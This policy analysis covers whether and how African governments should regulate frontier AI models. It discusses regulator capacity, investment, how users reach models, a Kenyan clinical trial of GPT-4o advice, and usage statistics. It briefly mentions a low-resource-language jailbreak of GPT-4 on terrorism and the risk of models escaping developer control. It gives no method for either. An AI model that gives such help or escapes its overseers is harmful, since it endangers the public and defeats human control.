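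If developers train highly capable models on supercomputers or in rented data centres in the Global South, the host government can set conditions for what happens on its territory. Cassava's Cape Town site could in principle pass the 10^25 FLOP threshold in about five months, but nobody is using it to train a frontier model. The Olkaria data centre might have given Kenya more influence if it had gone ahead. Governments that compete for such projects are also in a poor position to attach demanding conditions.

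Human feedback work is more familiar in Africa. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare or score a model's answers, and the developer uses their judgements to train the model. Kenya already has a related industry. Ugwumba (2026), in *Why ‘Development’ Is the Wrong Regulatory Concept for African AI Governance*, reports that Kenyans working for the outsourcing company Sama labelled traumatic content for OpenAI at $1.32 an hour. A country where many people do feedback work could, for example, require the companies to disclose what the work is for.

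But the work can move easily. Ugwumba also reports that after facing lawsuits in Nairobi, Meta secretly moved content moderation to Accra. Developers can also replace some human feedback with feedback from other models. A single African state that regulated the work would probably lose it before changing how anyone trained a model, although Kenya and Ghana could make moving less attractive by adopting the same rules.

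Fine-tuning open models is the route most African countries could face soonest, because it needs little compute. Abungu and colleagues worry that someone might fine-tune a powerful open model into a more dangerous one. A government could regulate fine-tuning at home, but it would have little bargaining power over the company that released the model. This route also depends on developers continuing to publish their strongest models.

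That leaves international rules, where the number of countries matters. Africa has 54 of the 193 seats in the United Nations General Assembly, and eight of the 40 members of the UN's new scientific panel on AI are African (Tombe and Kilungu, *Priorities for Africa*, 2026). Abungu and colleagues point to earlier negotiations in which developing countries changed the terms of debate by arguing that cutting carbon would hold back growth and that public health came before patents. They also ask what would happen if the same countries decided that highly capable AI was crucial to their development, in which case their votes could weaken safety rules.

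A coalition is almost certainly the only one of these routes with much promise for Burundi or Togo. South Africa is trying to build one through its BRICS proposal. It would have the advantage of including China, which has frontier developers, but few African states belong to BRICS.

### Few staff and more urgent work

The premise about capacity has much better evidence. Two technology law scholars, Kinfe Yilma and Grace Mutung'u, write in allAfrica's *AI Regulation in Africa* (2026) that many African countries have passed data protection laws without setting up a body to oversee them, or without giving that body the money to enforce them. They expect new AI laws to remain aspirational too. Menzi Ndhlovu, an analyst at the Cape Town consultancy Signal Risk, told African Business (*Global AI Summit on Africa*, 2025) that many African governments do not know enough about AI's capabilities and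 must understand them before trying to regulate.

In *Kenya urged to pilot AI regulatory Sandbox* (Kamau, 2026), Kenya's technology envoy, Philip Thigo, describes agreement among officials and companies that Kenya should train its existing regulators instead of creating new ones. That is a reason not to create an AI Commissioner, but a trained official at an existing regulator could still oversee frontier developers.

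Even people who want African governments to pay more attention to advanced AI accept that those governments have other priorities. In *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, a paper for the Canadian think tank CIGI, Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024) concede that poverty, conflict and weak institutions consume much of these countries' attention and resources.

Yilma and Mutung'u object to copying European AI laws, but do not conclude that Africa should go without its own. They want legislators to begin by asking how companies and governments use AI in Africa, who controls the data and who bears the harm. A shortage of staff is a problem for rules written this way too. A lending rule might require visits to hundreds of lenders, while a frontier rule with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would cover a few dozen models, or perhaps about a hundred, from far fewer companies.

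#### The opportunity-cost argument

The strongest case for leaving frontier rules aside is that a small regulator should put any additional effort where it changes outcomes most, and that this will not be on models it cannot inspect. This argument does not require frontier rules to be pointless. It is a reconstruction, not an official position. The nearest official counterpart is a remark in Semafor's *Africa’s AI ambitions take the spotlight in Rwanda* by Kashifu Inuwa Abdullahi, the head of Nigeria's technology agency NITDA, that the government "wants to focus on applications", but he was talking about investment, not enforcement.

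Some invented numbers show how the argument works. Suppose a regulator can hire one more officer. If the officer spends a year on mobile lenders, there is an even chance of ending an unlawful practice that costs 100,000 borrowers $20 each. The expected benefit is

0.5 × 100,000 × $20 = $1 million.

A year of work on frontier developers would need a one-in-a-thousand chance of preventing $1 billion in damage, the sum in California's definition of catastrophic risk, to be worth as much as a year spent investigating lenders. That chance seems far too high for a single officer in Kampala who can't see the model and whose letters the developer can ignore. On these numbers, the officer should investigate the lenders.

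The result depends on how much work the frontier rule takes. If it only required developers to send Uganda the safety documents they already publish elsewhere, an officer might need one week a year to handle them. With 45 working weeks a year, that week would have to produce only about $22,000 in expected benefit, equivalent to a one-in-45,000 chance of preventing the same damage. The rule could also bring smaller benefits, such as a contact at the company to call when a chatbot gives dangerous advice in Luganda.

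The argument also assumes that the regulator acts alone. If twenty countries funded one team to examine frontier models, each would pay a twentieth of the cost, and a developer would find the team harder to ignore. Gibson reports that Vodacom and the law firm Bowmans, in a policy paper, call for African countries to agree on common terms and risk classifications. They want this mainly to make cross-border business easier, but shared definitions would also make a joint team possible.

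The opportunity-cost argument therefore works against only some frontier rules. It gives Uganda a good reason not to build its own laboratory for testing dangerous capabilities, at least while its lenders go unsupervised, but a weak reason to refuse documents and incident reports that cost almost nothing to receive.

### Would early rules deter investment?

Several officials and business figures warn that Africa could regulate AI too soon. ITPulse's *AI is a collaborative partner in driving innovation, says Inuwa* (2025) reports that NITDA's head said in July 2025 that "rather than rushing to regulate based on fear", the agency experiments with companies and uses what it learns to write later rules. Thigo supports a 90-day regulatory sandbox, in which companies test new products under supervision, to avoid stifling a young sector. TechCabal's *How Nigeria, Kenya and South Africa rewrote the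 continent’s digital rulebook* (2025) describes a wider concern that that year's many large digital laws could slow innovation before it takes off.

The law firm Bowmans argues in Afriwise's *Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026* that the list of high-risk sectors in Kenya's bill would cover many routine applications. It also objects that the bill would require disclosures about the purpose and limits of every AI system, however harmless, and that its AI duties could duplicate or contradict data protection duties.

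Many of these people have a commercial interest. Bowmans advises companies that would have to comply. Shikoh Gitau, who, with Kavengi Kitonga, wrote the Tech Policy Press article against hasty regulation, runs a digital innovation company. The American Chamber of Commerce in Kenya helped organise the meeting that proposed the sandbox. They may still be right, since companies know better than most what compliance costs. But Bowmans, Gitau and Kitonga do not name any project that an AI rule stopped, or compare investment before and after a law.

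The claim is hard to test in Africa because neither Kenya nor Nigeria has yet had a comprehensive AI law in force. Electricity and finance have been the main obstacles to new data centres, including the stalled one at Olkaria. This suggests AI rules have not been an important constraint so far, though a badly written law could become one.

The sums said to be at stake also need to be read with caution. Vodacom and Bowmans say in their paper that AI could add $1.5 trillion to Africa's economy by 2030 if the continent captures 10 per cent of the global AI market. Africa produces only about 3 per cent of the world's economic output, so this figure is an ambition rather than a forecast. It also doesn't show how much any particular rule would reduce the gain.

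Even if rules do deter builders, frontier rules are the kind that should deter African builders least. A law that began at the higher European threshold would give Lelapa AI no new duties, because its model InkubaLM falls far below that threshold. Kenya's bill, by contrast, would require disclosures from a two-person start-up with a homework app. Protecting local builders is therefore a stronger reason to oppose rules on uses than to oppose frontier rules.

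Local companies could still suffer indirectly. If a developer earned $1 million a year in a country and expected to spend $2 million complying with its law, it might withdraw its model, and every start-up that had built on the model would have to switch to another. This is a serious risk for small markets that invent their own tests or paperwork. The risk is much smaller if the country accepts the test results and paperwork the developer already produces for the EU or California, or if several countries set the same requirements.

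Some complaints are more about vagueness than strictness. Bowmans criticises the Kenyan bill for leaving the criteria for high-risk systems to later regulations. Vodacom's Ayman Essam, quoted by Gibson, says that a phased approach, in which rules develop alongside the institutions enforcing them, "can help create certainty". Although a compute threshold has many faults, a company can work out in advance whether a model will exceed it.

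### Compute before control

Gitau and Kitonga give the fullest argument for building an AI industry first. They say that effective regulation requires a functioning ecosystem of data, infrastructure (including compute), skilled people and a market. Africa is short of all four, so they want policymakers to deal with those shortages and rely on privacy and data protection law for now. Otherwise, they write, "there will be no ecosystem to regulate".

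The evidence that officials hold this view comes mainly from what they work on. Thigo's meeting in Nairobi was about attracting investment in compute, data and talent. Abdullahi told Semafor that Nigeria was asking Google and local providers to build data centres. Neither said that Kenya or Nigeria should wait until it has enough GPUs before adopting frontier rules, so that stronger claim is again an inference.

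Data protection law is a weak substitute in the meantime, since many countries do not enforce it and it covers only dangers that involve personal data.

It is also hard to say when the waiting would end. If the test is having a computer that could train a model past 10^25 FLOP, South Africa has arguably met it already. If it is Africa having a reasonable share of the world's data-centre capacity, the forecasts suggest that its share could be lower in 2030 than it is now. If it is an African company training frontier models, that may never happen. A senior attorney at Rwanda's justice ministry, writing in The New Times, calls it short-sighted and dangerous to delay until a country reaches "some undefined threshold of readiness", because AI already influences decisions in health, education and finance there.

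Abdullahi's own reasoning also gives a reason not to wait. Abdullahi argued that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, had shown that countries can get similar quality to OpenAI's with smaller infrastructure. If so, a shortage of compute will not keep powerful models out of Nigeria, and the country could need rules for them well before it has large data centres.

A regulator needs some compute to test models itself, but not much. Renting eight H100s for a week takes 1,344 GPU hours, which would cost about $18,000 at the African price or $3,000 at the cheapest rate abroad. That much compute is enough to put tens of thousands of questions in Yoruba or Amharic to many open-weight models. Finding people who can write the questions and judge the answers would be harder.

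Other writers reject the idea that infrastructure and rules have to compete. Brookings' *Why Africa should sequence, not rush into AI* also recommends that African countries take steps in order, but it counts regulation among the foundations, along with infrastructure and regional coordination. Ramaphosa asked for both stronger safeguards and "simultaneous investment in sovereign AI capacity". Rules and infrastructure mostly draw on different resources, since the salaries of a few officials would cover very little of the cost of a data centre.

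Ugwumba goes further and argues that putting development first can prevent regulation, with Nigeria's AI strategy as the main example. Meta, Google and Microsoft were partners in the workshop that developed the strategy, and Google committed $2.1 million to a fund supporting it. The strategy's map of the industry lists Google and Microsoft as "Platform Enablers" and "Support Systems", and has no category for regulated companies. On this account, Nigeria seems to have no companies to regulate partly because its strategy treats the ones it could regulate as donors.

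This is a fair criticism of the process, although Ugwumba does not show that the companies kept any particular rule out. A ministry with few AI specialists may have turned to Google because it had nobody else to ask. Ugwumba proposes replacing "development" with checkable objectives, such as equal minimum pay for outsourced AI workers and domestic staff in equivalent jobs. The same approach would work for models. A government could ask what share of harmful requests in Hausa a chatbot refuses.

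### Exposure to models built elsewhere

The CIGI paper makes the positive case for taking an interest in frontier rules. It defines "highly capable AI" as systems that match or exceed people at economically valuable work and can pursue long-term goals with little supervision. In 2024 Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues expected such systems in five to ten years. They argue that countries in the Global South would suffer more from them because of weak state institutions, recurring armed conflict, economies that depend on cheap labour, high trust in technology and cultures with less global influence.

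If AI makes weapons or propaganda more effective, it will do the most damage where people are already fighting. Africa had about 31 conflicts involving a state in 2020, and more than 50 between non-state groups in 2017. The economic argument is that rich countries could automate the call-centre and IT work they now send abroad, and perhaps later some manufacturing, which would take away the main advantage of low-wage countries.

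The paper also uses Myanmar as a precedent. Internet access there rose from less than one per cent of people in 2011 to about 44 per cent by 2020. Social media platforms, all developed abroad, spread quickly and carried hate speech that worsened ethnic violence.

The argument that African countries are exposed to AI risks is persuasive, but exposure alone does not justify frontier rules. The CIGI paper describes six risks, and these rules would help with some far more than others.

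| Risk | What frontier rules could do | What might do more |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of jobs and export income | almost nothing | training, tax and trade policy |
| More damaging armed conflict | limit help with weapons and cyberattacks | arms control, especially for drones |
| Lasting authoritarian rule | little, if the government is the user | courts and constitutional limits |
| Mass manipulation | make developers test for it and look for campaigns | election and social media rules |
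| Cultural subordination | little | funding for local languages and data |
| Models acting against human intentions | require tests and safeguards before release | international agreement |

National wealth and institutions matter least for the last risk, because a model that escaped its developer's control could do harm anywhere. An African government acting alone also has the least chance of changing the outcome there. It has a better chance with manipulation, since a regulator who knows the country's languages and politics could spot campaigns that a developer in California would miss.

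Tombe and Kilungu describe recent African cases that complicate the argument. During Kenya's 2024 protests against new taxes, networks of accounts used AI-generated images to promote pro-government hashtags. In Ethiopia, a former state minister shared an AI-generated video urging the country to acquire the Eritrean port of Assab. Many image generators could produce such material, including ones far below any compute threshold. In both countries, the people using AI to mislead the public included supporters or former members of the government that would enforce an AI law.

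Kenyan protesters also used AI. Developers built a chatbot called Finance Bill GPT that explained the 300-page tax bill clause by clause. Tombe and Kilungu report that the government shut down the internet and faced accusations of making online critics disappear. If a frontier law let officials demand user records from AI companies, officials could use those records to trace a propaganda network, but also to find the people behind that chatbot. Requiring companies to report serious incidents without naming users would carry much less of that risk.

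## How frontier models reach African users

African users reach frontier models by seven main routes, and in most cases the computation happens on another continent. The routes differ in who contracts with whom, and this largely determines whom a regulator could contact when something goes wrong.

| Route | Contract | Where the model runs | Whom a regulator could contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer app | user and developer | developer's servers, usually abroad | developer |
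| Assistant inside a messaging app | user and messaging company | messaging company's servers, usually abroad | messaging company |
| Student or telecom offer | sponsor and developer, and often user and developer | developer's servers | university or telecoms company, then developer |
| Programming interface | local firm and developer | developer's servers | local firm, then developer |
| Cloud contract | local firm and cloud company | a region the contract allows | local firm, then cloud company |
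| Government agreement | ministry and developer | depends on the contract | ministry and developer |
| Downloaded open-weight model | none beyond the licence | user's own or rented machine | whoever runs the copy, if anyone can find them |

Consumer apps are the simplest way to reach a frontier model. Someone in Kumasi accepts OpenAI's terms, types a question into ChatGPT and gets an answer from the company's servers. Free plans remove the need for an international bank card, which few Africans have. Citizen Digital's *Kenya leads AI use in East Africa, but still below global average* reports Microsoft's view that the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek spread in poorer countries because it is free.

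Messaging apps make access even easier. Meta began adding its own assistant to WhatsApp in several African countries in 2024, so WhatsApp users there can use it without installing anything else. Because Meta runs both the assistant and WhatsApp, a regulator with a contact there for WhatsApp complaints could use the same contact for the assistant. Reaching the developer is harder when a charity or bank runs its own WhatsApp chatbot on another company's model. Users see only the name of the charity or bank and may not know that a frontier model wrote the reply.

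In student and telecom offers, a sponsor pays or supplies the connection. Anthropic has provided 2,000 paid Claude licences for Rwandan educators and a Claude-based learning companion in eight African countries. In Nigeria, the telecoms group MTN and the Gates Foundation have begun a four-year, $25 million maternal health programme that combines AI tools with phones and connectivity. It aims to reach 500,000 women by 2030, according to *Gates Foundation and MTN launch AI maternal health platform* (Gioino, 2026). The regulator can question a licensed local company about a telecom service like this, whichever model it uses. Kenya has also discussed hosting an OpenAI Academy in Nairobi, according to *Kenya in Talks With OpenAI to Bring First OpenAI Academy* (Whitehead, 2026).

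A bank is more likely to buy a model through a cloud company it already uses. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models this way, and Amazon sells access to Claude. The bank may never deal with the developer, and its contract may let the cloud company process requests outside Africa if the nearest data centres lack suitable chips. A central bank could demand to see the contract, but it would learn about the model mainly from documents the developer chose to publish.

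### A programming interface in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, a private network of 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, has the best-documented deployment. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma rather than a medical degree, see most of its patients. The officers record each visit in a system from the Indian company Easy Clinic. In 2024 the system gained a tool called AI Consult. When an officer pressed a button, the tool sent the visit's notes, without the patient's identity, to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which returned comments on the diagnosis and treatment.

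Officers used the tool in 36,670 of 78,366 consultations between July and September 2024 (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026, *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*). Physicians then reviewed 1,469 of these. They judged that 99 per cent of the replies agreed with local guidelines, but 115 replies, or 7.8 per cent, contained harmful advice, most often an unsuitable medicine. The concern was major in 37 cases. Officers wholly or partly adopted the harmful advice in 67 cases. In 118 consultations, the tool reduced or removed a risk in the officer's own notes. Follow-up reviews found no patient harmed by the advice.

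For comparison, the reviewers had safety concerns about 547 (37 per cent) of the initial notes, which the officers wrote unaided. A rule that kept the tool out of the clinics would have prevented its mistakes but left most of these safety concerns in place.

Some of the model's mistakes involved local usage or conditions. It read "FGC", which the officer had written for "fair general condition", as female genital circumcision. It also flagged a blood oxygen level of 95 per cent as abnormal, although this is normal at Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 metres. A developer testing the model in California would probably not find either fault.

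A second version read the notes automatically and showed a green, yellow or red signal. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of this version with 103 clinical officers and more than 9,000 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 per cent of patients whose officer had the tool and 2.0 per cent of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with the tool, but the result was also consistent with no effect. The tool improved the officers' notes and treatment plans. Independent reviewers linked no serious event to it, although the trial was too small to detect rare severe harms.

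*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of about 40,000 visits in the same network, found fewer diagnostic and treatment errors. Staff of Penda, OpenAI and Nairobi County wrote it together. Penda staff also co-wrote the two later papers, but OpenAI staff did not.

A Kenyan clinic network, an Indian software company and an American developer share responsibility for AI Consult. Kenya's medical device regulator, the Pharmacy and Poisons Board, decided that the tool fell outside its scope. The trial needed approval from an ethics committee, two counties and the national research commission, but they approved it as research. A clinic that bought the tool without running a trial would presumably need few of these approvals.

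### Agreements with governments

Rwanda has links with two rival American developers. In February 2026 its government signed a three-year memorandum of understanding with Anthropic, the company's first with an African government to cover several sectors. The agreement gives government software teams access to Claude and Claude Code, along with training and API credits. Anthropic also promised to support the Ministry of Health's work on cervical cancer, malaria and maternal deaths. The agreement incorporates the 2025 education deal.

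*Government of Rwanda and Anthropic strengthen partnership to advance AI*, from Rwanda's Ministry of ICT and Innovation, describes the same three areas but omits the number of licences and countries. Neither announcement gives a price or says where Claude will process government data or who must report faults to whom. A memorandum of this kind usually records intentions, so any binding terms would be in later contracts. The education part is the most concrete. The health part lists goals but names no tool or clinic, so it is better counted as a plan than as a deployment.

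The second link is OpenAI's *Horizon 1000* (2026), a programme with the Gates Foundation. The two have committed $50 million in funding, technology and technical support, and aim to reach 1,000 African primary care clinics and their surrounding communities by 2028. They are starting in Rwanda. Kenya, South Africa and Nigeria are to follow, according to EMPHNET's *Gates and OpenAI Team Up to Pilot AI Solutions*. Six months after the launch, allAfrica's *What Major Projects Are Funded By Bill Gates in Rwanda?* (2026) still reported that the initiative "plans" to equip the clinics.

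The commitment comes to $50,000 a clinic, and the model would probably use very little of it. Running the tool in the Kenyan trial cost four cents a patient, so an average Penda clinic, with about 19,600 visits a year, would spend about $800 a year on the model. Most of the remaining cost would be for computers, connections, training and adapting the software to local records.

Evidence from Rwanda is at an earlier stage. *Assessing the potential utility of large language models* (Menon, Shimelash and colleagues, 2025) sets out a plan to record consultations by community health workers in two districts and assess whether language models could improve their decisions. These workers often have no formal clinical training, so they may find it harder than Penda's officers to recognise bad advice.

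### Open-weight models

Downloading a model solves several problems African developers have with foreign services. They don't need an account or have to pay in dollars for each question, and a hospital can keep patients' records on its own machine. They can also fine-tune the model for a language that its original developer neglected. The Kenyan start-up UPEO Labs, for example, has built on Meta's Llama models. Brookings reports that DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model released in January 2025, rivalled the best closed models at about 3 per cent of their running cost.

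The hardware a model needs depends mainly on its size. A model with 8 billion parameters takes 16 gigabytes of memory at 16 bits per parameter, but only 4 gigabytes when compressed to four bits, which is small enough for an ordinary laptop. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters and needs about 671 gigabytes at eight bits each, slightly more than the 640 gigabytes in a server with eight H100s. A start-up in Kampala can therefore run a small model itself but would probably rent access to a large one from a hosting company abroad. That company could see the traffic and cut off a user, much as the developer of a closed model can.

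People who use DeepSeek's free app are in a similar position. The app sends questions to DeepSeek's own servers, so its users have an account and a provider, and a regulator has a company to contact, even though DeepSeek also publishes its models' weights. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* finds that the app is popular in poorer countries. Press coverage nonetheless treats this as a success for open-source AI.

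A developer cannot monitor or recall a copy of a model that runs on someone else's machine. OpenAI could ban the accounts that targeted Ghana's election because their messages passed through its servers. If the organisation behind them had run an open-weight model on an office computer in Accra, no AI company would have had any record of it. A developer can publish a corrected version of a faulty model, but a clinic in Kisumu may go on using the old one for years without knowing about the fault.

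The same permanence also has advantages, because nobody can withdraw the model, raise its price or change it. A hospital can therefore test one version thoroughly and keep it. AI Consult lacks this protection because OpenAI decides how long to offer each version of GPT-4o, and the results of the Kenyan trial apply only to the version tested.

Open weights also leave African developers dependent on foreign companies for the next model. Brookings points out that model developers alone decide what to release and to whom. Sienka Dounia, an African safety researcher, told Brookings that requests for access to models had met with scepticism. If a company stops publishing weights, users can keep the old ones, but those who rely on them fall further behind each year.

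### How many people use them

The best country comparison comes from Microsoft, which estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product in a given period. It takes anonymised data on the use of its own software, adjusts for each country's devices, internet access and population, and scales the results up for mobile phones. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. The table's figures for early 2026 come from iAfrica and Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), and those for late 2025 come from Citizen Digital.

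| Country | Share of people aged 15–64 | Period |
|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 23.1% | early 2026 |
| Namibia, Botswana | about 15% | early 2026 |
| Egypt | 14.8% | early 2026 |
| Nigeria | 10.1% | early 2026 |
| Democratic Republic of the Congo | 7.8% | late 2025 |
| Uganda, Tanzania, Burundi, South Sudan, Somalia | 6.8% | late 2025 |
| Rwanda | 6.3% | late 2025 |
| World | 17.8% | early 2026 |

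The five East African countries with identical figures were almost certainly given a regional average rather than measured separately. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) explains that Microsoft does this when it has too little data for a country, which affects many countries in sub-Saharan Africa. The 6.8 per cent is therefore no evidence about Burundi in particular, where very few people are online. The estimate is also weaker for countries where most people have a phone and few own a computer, because it then depends heavily on the scaling.

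Only 10.1 per cent of Nigeria's roughly 130 million working-age people are users, but that is about 13 million people, more than South Africa's 10 million or so.

#### The 42.1 per cent in Kenya

A much higher figure circulates for Kenya. Byaruhanga, in *Kenya Doesn't Have an AI Regulation Gap, It Has an Accountability Gap*, reports that 42.1 per cent of surveyed adults online use AI tools. Kanali (2025), in *Kenya tops global rankings for ChatGPT use*, traces the figure to a July 2025 report by DataReportal and Meltwater. In that report, it is the share of Kenyan internet users aged 16 and over who had used ChatGPT in the past month, so it covers only one product and excludes everyone who is offline.

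Later editions gave higher figures. PhilSTAR Life's *Pinoys among top ChatGPT users in the world* (2025) gives 49.5 per cent for Kenya in the October 2025 edition, from a survey by the research company GWI. By mid-2026 the figure was 97.5 per cent, according to ITWeb Africa's *Kenya tops global AI usage rankings*. The newer figure counts any AI tool, while the earlier ones counted only ChatGPT, so the increase does not mean that use doubled.

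About half of Kenyans are outside the surveyed population. DataReportal's *Digital 2025* (2025) counted 27.4 million internet users in Kenya. It also equated 68.8 million mobile connections to 121 per cent of the population, which implies about 57 million people. If 42.1 per cent of all internet users had used ChatGPT, that would be

0.421 × 27.4 million ≈ 11.5 million people,

or about 20 per cent of the population. This is probably too high, because the 27.4 million include children and people who join online survey panels tend to be keener users than average.

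Microsoft's estimate is far lower. In its data for early 2026, Kenya ranks below Egypt, so the Kenyan share was under 14.8 per cent of people aged 15 to 64, or fewer than about 5 million.

Missing internet access explains only part of this gap. In the United States, where almost everyone is online, the 2026 survey found that 71.5 per cent of online adults used AI each month, according to Maputo Fast Forward's *Kenya tops global ranking for Artificial Intelligence use*. Microsoft's figure for the country is 31.3 per cent. The difference there comes from the survey's choice of respondents, its broad question or both. It is safe to conclude that Kenyans who are online use AI heavily and that use across Kenya's whole population is below the world average. Kenya's first place in the ranking applies only to people online in the 54 markets surveyed.

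#### What the developers' own data show

OpenAI's figures show that ChatGPT use is growing fast in Africa, but not how many Africans use it. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that weekly users have grown fastest in Africa and Asia since July 2023, relative to each region's own starting point. By this measure, a region that grows from one million users to ten million outpaces one that grows from 50 million to 200 million, although it gains far fewer users. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) also ranks places by messages per head and finds that parts of Africa rose faster than most of the world in the second quarter of 2026.

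Anthropic's *Economic Index* divides a country's share of Claude use by its share of the working-age population. A score of 1 means that a country uses Claude in proportion to its working-age population. In September 2025, Nigeria scored 0.2 and Singapore scored 4.6. In the January 2026 edition, Anthropic found that income per head still explained much of the difference between countries.

The country data from OpenAI and Anthropic leave out some of the routes that matter most in Africa. OpenAI counts messages from individual accounts, and Anthropic's index covers its Claude.ai service. Penda's 36,670 consultations would not appear in either, because they went through an API. Even a complete count of accounts would miss the patients, who never used the software. People in Mathare who have no phone can still receive treatment chosen with the help of a frontier model, so more people are exposed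 to these models than use them.

### Why little local compute goes with much use

Using a model requires very little compute from the user. At four cents a patient, the whole Penda network would spend about $12,500 a year on GPT-4o if officers used it at every visit. Renting one H100 for a year costs about $19,000 at the cheapest foreign price and $119,000 at the African price. Penda has no reason to own a GPU because it can pay for GPT-4o per question.

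Serving a whole country takes more, though perhaps less than the shortage suggests. Suppose that a model uses 70 billion parameters for each token and that each needs about two operations. An answer of 500 tokens then takes

2 × 70 × 10^9 × 500 = 7 × 10^13 FLOP.

If 13 million Nigerians each asked ten questions a day, about 1,050 H100s running at a tenth of their peak speed could answer them. Busy hours would require more, and a reasoning model that writes ten times as many tokens would require ten times as many chips. Still, Cassava's 2,000 GPUs in Cape Town could in principle serve an open-weight model of this size to all of Nigeria's current users.

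People in Lagos use distant servers partly because Nigeria has few GPUs, but also because the most popular models are closed and their developers choose where to run them. African data centres could not serve ChatGPT or Claude unless OpenAI or Anthropic agreed. More data centres would give users an alternative, but would not by themselves give anyone in Africa control over a closed model, even if its developer rented space in Nairobi.

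Scarcity therefore makes African users more dependent on foreign developers but no less exposed to their models. If a developer raises its prices, leaves a market or changes its model for the worse, a firm with no local substitute has to accept it. Byaruhanga makes a similar point about Kenya's high ranking, arguing that "to call this 'adoption' is to mistake dependence for agency". Kenya's technology envoy, Philip Thigo, drew a more practical conclusion from the same survey, telling The Standard that heavy use of AI was a reason for Kenya to build more data centres.

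### Harms that have occurred and harms that people expect

The evidence on harm in Africa ranges from checked records to forecasts. The clinic studies are among the strongest evidence, although they found harmful advice but no injured patients. If the rates in the sample held for all 36,670 consultations, about 2,900 replies would have contained harmful advice and about 1,700 final notes would have reflected it. This projection is rough because the reviewers examined only the tool's longest form of advice.

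The Ghanaian election campaign is also a real incident, but nobody has shown that its comments changed any votes. There is better evidence of harm to the Kenyan workers who labelled traumatic material for OpenAI, although that harm came from making a model rather than using one. Frontier rules on testing and incident reports would not have prevented it.

The AI-generated political images and video in Kenya and Ethiopia have not been linked to a frontier model. Byaruhanga also counts the TikTok and Facebook feeds among the AI that harms Kenyans, citing a 2022 investigation into election disinformation on TikTok. Kenya has 18.4 million social media users, so these feeds may well influence more people than chatbots do. But a feed that ranks videos is not a general-purpose model, and a law with a compute threshold would not regulate it.

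In a test, researchers got GPT-4 to give advice in Zulu on terrorism. This proves that the model had this weakness, but not that anyone in South Africa exploited it.

The gravest dangers expected in Africa have not yet been observed there. They include help with biological weapons, large job losses in outsourced work and models that act against their users' intentions. The Kenyan trial also raises the smaller risk that clinicians who rely on the tool for years may lose some of their own skill, but its 14-day follow-up was too short to test this.

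The number of documented cases is a poor guide to how much harm has happened, because it depends on who was looking. Penda's errors are on record because researchers paid physicians to read each reply, and the Ghanaian accounts are on record because OpenAI searched its own data. Nobody routinely checks what a chatbot tells a mother in Kano about her child's fever, and if she uses a downloaded model, no company has a record of the answer.

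## What foreign frontier rules do for African users and firms

The EU, California and New York already regulate the companies that build frontier models, and African users should benefit from the duties that change the model itself. If European law makes a model safer in Paris, the same model should be safer in Nairobi, at no cost to Kenya. An African government could therefore accept that frontier models matter to its citizens and still leave their regulation to others. This is a better argument for doing nothing than the claim that frontier rules would apply to nobody. It mostly fails for duties to give someone information or rights, because the laws generally name authorities and people in their own territory.

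| Duty | Main provisions | What an African user or regulator gets |
|---|---|---|
| Test for severe risks and reduce them | AI Act, Article 55; SB 53 and RAISE Act frameworks | the corrected model, if the developer offers the same version |
| Protect the weights against theft | AI Act, Article 55; SB 53 and RAISE Act frameworks | the full benefit |
| Publish safety frameworks and release reports | SB 53, section 22757.12; RAISE Act | the same documents as everyone else |
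| Give documentation to companies that build on the model | AI Act, Article 53 | nothing by right, unless the company sells in the EU |
| Tell people that they are dealing with AI | AI Act, Article 50 | the notice, if the developer shows it everywhere |
| Report serious incidents | AI Act, Articles 55 and 73; SB 53, section 22757.13; RAISE Act | nothing by right |
| Hear complaints and explain decisions | AI Act, Articles 85 and 86 | very little |
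| Protect whistleblowers | AI Act, Article 87; California Labor Code, from section 1107 | any fixes that follow, but little protection for African workers |

### Duties that travel with the model

A model's weights are the same wherever it runs. If a developer finds in testing that a model helps with biological weapons and trains it to refuse, a student in Accra gets the corrected version too. Ghana would gain little by repeating the same test in English.

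The benefits of security rules extend abroad even more fully, because someone who stole a model's weights could use them against any country. A well-guarded data centre in Texas therefore protects people in Lagos whether or not they use the model. According to Brookings, the frameworks California requires must describe how developers protect unreleased weights, and developers must review the frameworks every year.

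Anyone with an internet connection can also read the published documents. Ghana's central bank could use a Californian release report to check whether a model supports Twi before a lender uses it with customers. The reports also summarise the results of catastrophic risk assessments. New York's law will add little here because it requires identical frameworks and reports, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains.

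Even these duties have gaps. Some safeguards, such as filters, account checks and monitoring, are software separate from the model's weights, and a developer can run them differently in each country. European law would probably do little about a weaker filter that operated only in Africa. It also does not cover models that a developer never offers in Europe.

African regulators also depend on others to enforce publication requirements. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports a complaint by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had promised, including of the danger of losing control of a model. If the complaint is correct, an African regulator relying on those assessments would not have had them and could not have compelled OpenAI to publish them.

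### Who receives an incident report

Incident reports show most clearly where the protection stops. Each law names its own recipient.

| Law | Who receives the report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 (most advanced models) | the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, authorities in EU countries | without undue delay |
| AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | the authority of the EU country where the incident happened | usually 15 days at most, less for a death |
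| California, SB 53 | the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act | a new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |

The law firm summary *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the New York deadline. Both American laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

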